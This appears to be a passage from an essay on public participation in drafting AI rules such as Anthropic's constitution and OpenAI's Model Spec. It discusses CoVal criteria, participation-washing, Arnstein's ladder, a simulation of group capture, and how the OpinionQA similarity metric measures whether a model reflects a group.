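The short version keeps at most four criteria for each request. Language models, with human review, merge similar criteria and select highly rated ones that don't conflict. A response's score is the share of the selected criteria it meets. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short lists often reflect "the biases of dominant perspectives in our participant pool".

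One of their examples concerns people outside the conversation. A manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The full list of criteria includes a clear moral objection to discrimination and a request for a neutral tone, which may conflict with that objection. The short list omits both. It keeps a warning about legal risks and a point about the business advantages of women leaders, which both appeal to the manager's interests. The other two criteria help the applicants more, by challenging the stereotype and ruling out advertisements aimed at men.

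The researchers then asked 982 people, about 300 of them new to the project, to rank new responses to 140 of the requests. The response with the higher score won a little over 60 percent of individual comparisons. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking on about three quarters of pairs, with almost no difference between the full and short lists. This is good evidence that four criteria can predict what the crowd prefers, but it doesn't show that the short lists preserve minority views, because losing a view held by one person in 17 would barely affect the average.

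### What reached the documents now in use

According to Anthropic's March 2024 model card for Claude 3, the company added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from the 2023 experiment. Published records rarely connect a rule for a widely used chatbot to input from a sample of the public.

Anthropic sought outside experts' comments on the January 2026 constitution, but hasn't described any sample of the public whose input shaped the text. The company's survey of almost 52,000 Americans finished weeks before publication, probably too late to have much effect. The public's influence is also harder to trace in an essay than in a list of principles, since an idea from the public may appear in a sentence that somebody else wrote.

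Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) argue in *Living constitutions* that an AI constitution should make clear who wrote it and for whom, and that readers should be able to trace each provision to a source that justifies it. They assessed Claude's constitution against these and three other criteria and concluded that it didn't cover critical points well enough.

The public's influence on the Model Spec is easier to establish. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that the next release would include changes based on its survey, and it credits other changes to public criticism. But the survey asked only about situations OpenAI had chosen. CoVal is a research dataset, not a set of rules for ChatGPT. Hitzig and colleagues stress that its criteria reflect participants' views, not OpenAI's.

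As far as the published record shows, the public has contributed at most a few rules and revisions to either company's document. Neither company has shown that a poorly organized group got a rule that most other participants didn't also want.

### Participation-washing and the final decision

Critics call it "participation-washing" when an organization consults people mainly to make a decision look legitimate. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of research on AI in journalism, collects several such warnings, including that participation can leave the distribution of power unchanged or even legitimize it. Beltoft and colleagues see the same risk in their own proposal and admit that it is hard to prevent through design.

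They recommend that organizers state how much power participants have, using Sherry Arnstein's 1969 scale. At the bottom, officials stage participation to support decisions they have already made. In the middle, officials inform or consult people but don't have to act on what they hear, which Arnstein called tokenism. At the top, citizens share or hold the power to decide. OpenAI's survey was a consultation. Anthropic's participants had more power because their votes and a formula selected the principles, but only for an experimental model.

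Both companies were fairly open about these limits, and both released their data, which a company interested only in appearances might not do. Huang and colleagues avoid claiming that their participants spoke for the American public. Some of the publicity was less careful, and a casual reader could easily conclude from it that the public had written Claude's rules. Anthropic's announcement suggested that members of the public had "collectively directed the behavior" of a language model, and the Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* called the result a success.

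Coyne's concern about misattributed responsibility applies if a company uses such a project to defend itself. If a benefits agency's chatbot gave harmful advice, OpenAI could point out that 1,000 people had largely agreed with its Spec. But OpenAI would still be responsible for the rules, because its staff chose the requests, interpreted the answers and approved the edits.

Developers have some good reasons to keep the final decision. Coyne notes that a company has a reputation to protect and perhaps an interest in what its product says. That argument is strong on questions of style but weak when the advice determines whether somebody outside the company gets paid. Coyne also argues that someone must remain accountable for harm. A court can hold a company liable, but it would make little sense to blame a thousand survey participants. As OpenAI says of political persuasion, people who judge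 one response at a time may miss a danger that appears only when a chatbot sends millions of them.

An organized group could also take over a public process. Beltoft and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens proposing rules to a committee of 50, with developers holding half the seats. The process held up until more than 55 percent of citizens were trying to insert harmful rules. When developers held three quarters of the seats, it held up even if every citizen was a bad actor. But the simulation assumed that developers never act in bad faith. It shows that a trustworthy majority from any group can protect a committee, but gives no reason to think that developers in particular can be trusted.

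These are arguments for a veto, but a company with a veto can still explain how it uses it. In an experiment described in *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), participants who could neither express their views nor see the votes found the process hollow. A participant in another version wanted a sentence or two on why a proposal had failed. Anthropic could have given its participants a similarly short explanation of how it handled the statement on marginalized communities. OpenAI went a little further in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*. It agreed to be a "committed audience" for a public exercise on AI risks, and the final report includes its response. This doesn't oblige OpenAI to act on the recommendations, but it makes them harder to ignore.

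Beltoft and colleagues would also keep the views that lost. If a group still objected to a rule after an informed discussion, their constitution would mark the rule as contested and print the group's version beside the main one. The same people would draft both, so that the minority's text isn't worse written. The group could then point to its version at the next review. To get it printed, though, somebody would have to prove that the disagreement is about values rather than facts, and that the whole group shares it rather than a few individuals. A tenants' union could probably do that, but tenants without a union would need help.

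The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* describes a tool that lets a community use Polis to write its own constitution. The tool could be useful to people who want a chatbot for themselves, but a landlord is unlikely to choose a chatbot that his tenants designed.

### Testing whether a model reflects a group

A group that gets its rule into a constitution still needs to know whether the model changed. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how well their models followed the principles, which is why they relied on general tests such as OpinionQA. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues introduced that test in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). It takes questions from Pew Research Center surveys and compares a model's answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. For each question,

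similarity = 1 − distance / (number of options − 1)

where the distance is how far along the scale of options the model's answers would have to move, on average, to match the group's.

For a yes-or-no question, similarity is 1 minus the difference in the share answering yes. Suppose 80 percent of claimants and 55 percent of the public think payments should continue during a check, and the model answers yes half the time. Its similarity is 0.95 to the public but only 0.70 to claimants. A developer who tested only for the public would see only the close match. The Public model's drop of 2 to 3 points is about what would happen if its share of yes answers had moved 2 to 3 percentage points further from each group's on every yes-or-no question.

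The test covers only the groups and subjects that Pew surveys, so it includes people with low incomes but not people who lost a flat because of a screening report. Durmus and colleagues extended the approach to other countries in 2023 and found that a model's answers tended to resemble opinion in the US and some European and South American countries. Both tests use multiple-choice questions, though, and a chatbot that picks "yes" from a list may give quite different advice when a caseworker asks for help with a file.

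More recent tests assess written responses, as Zhang and colleagues did in their five-country survey. CoVal also collects participants' reasons for their judgments. Hitzig and colleagues used participants' criteria to score five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and all five got well over half the available points. The versions that reason before answering did better than those that don't, and an internal version that refuses fewer harmful requests did worst. Hitzig and colleagues warn that a higher score isn't always better, since the criteria include participants' biases. They suggest reporting results separately for subgroups when participants are split.

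What counts as reflecting a group also depends on the chatbot's job. If 90 percent of people want to stop a payment and 10 percent want to continue it, a model could match them perfectly by advising each option in those proportions, but that would be an unreasonable way to run a benefits office. Beltoft and colleagues suggest that when a rule is contested, a chatbot could instead describe the range of reasonable views, use one version of the rule by default while allowing others, or leave the decision to a person. A test of the first approach would check whether the response includes the claimants' reasons, and a test of the last, whether the chatbot hands over the right cases.

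A developer could recruit 50 claimants through a benefits agency and pay them to write and rate criteria for twenty requests about benefits. It could then score the model before and after training, and compare it with a version trained without the claimants' input. Most of the requests should be ones a caseworker would type, because claimants never see those answers and have no other way to object to them.
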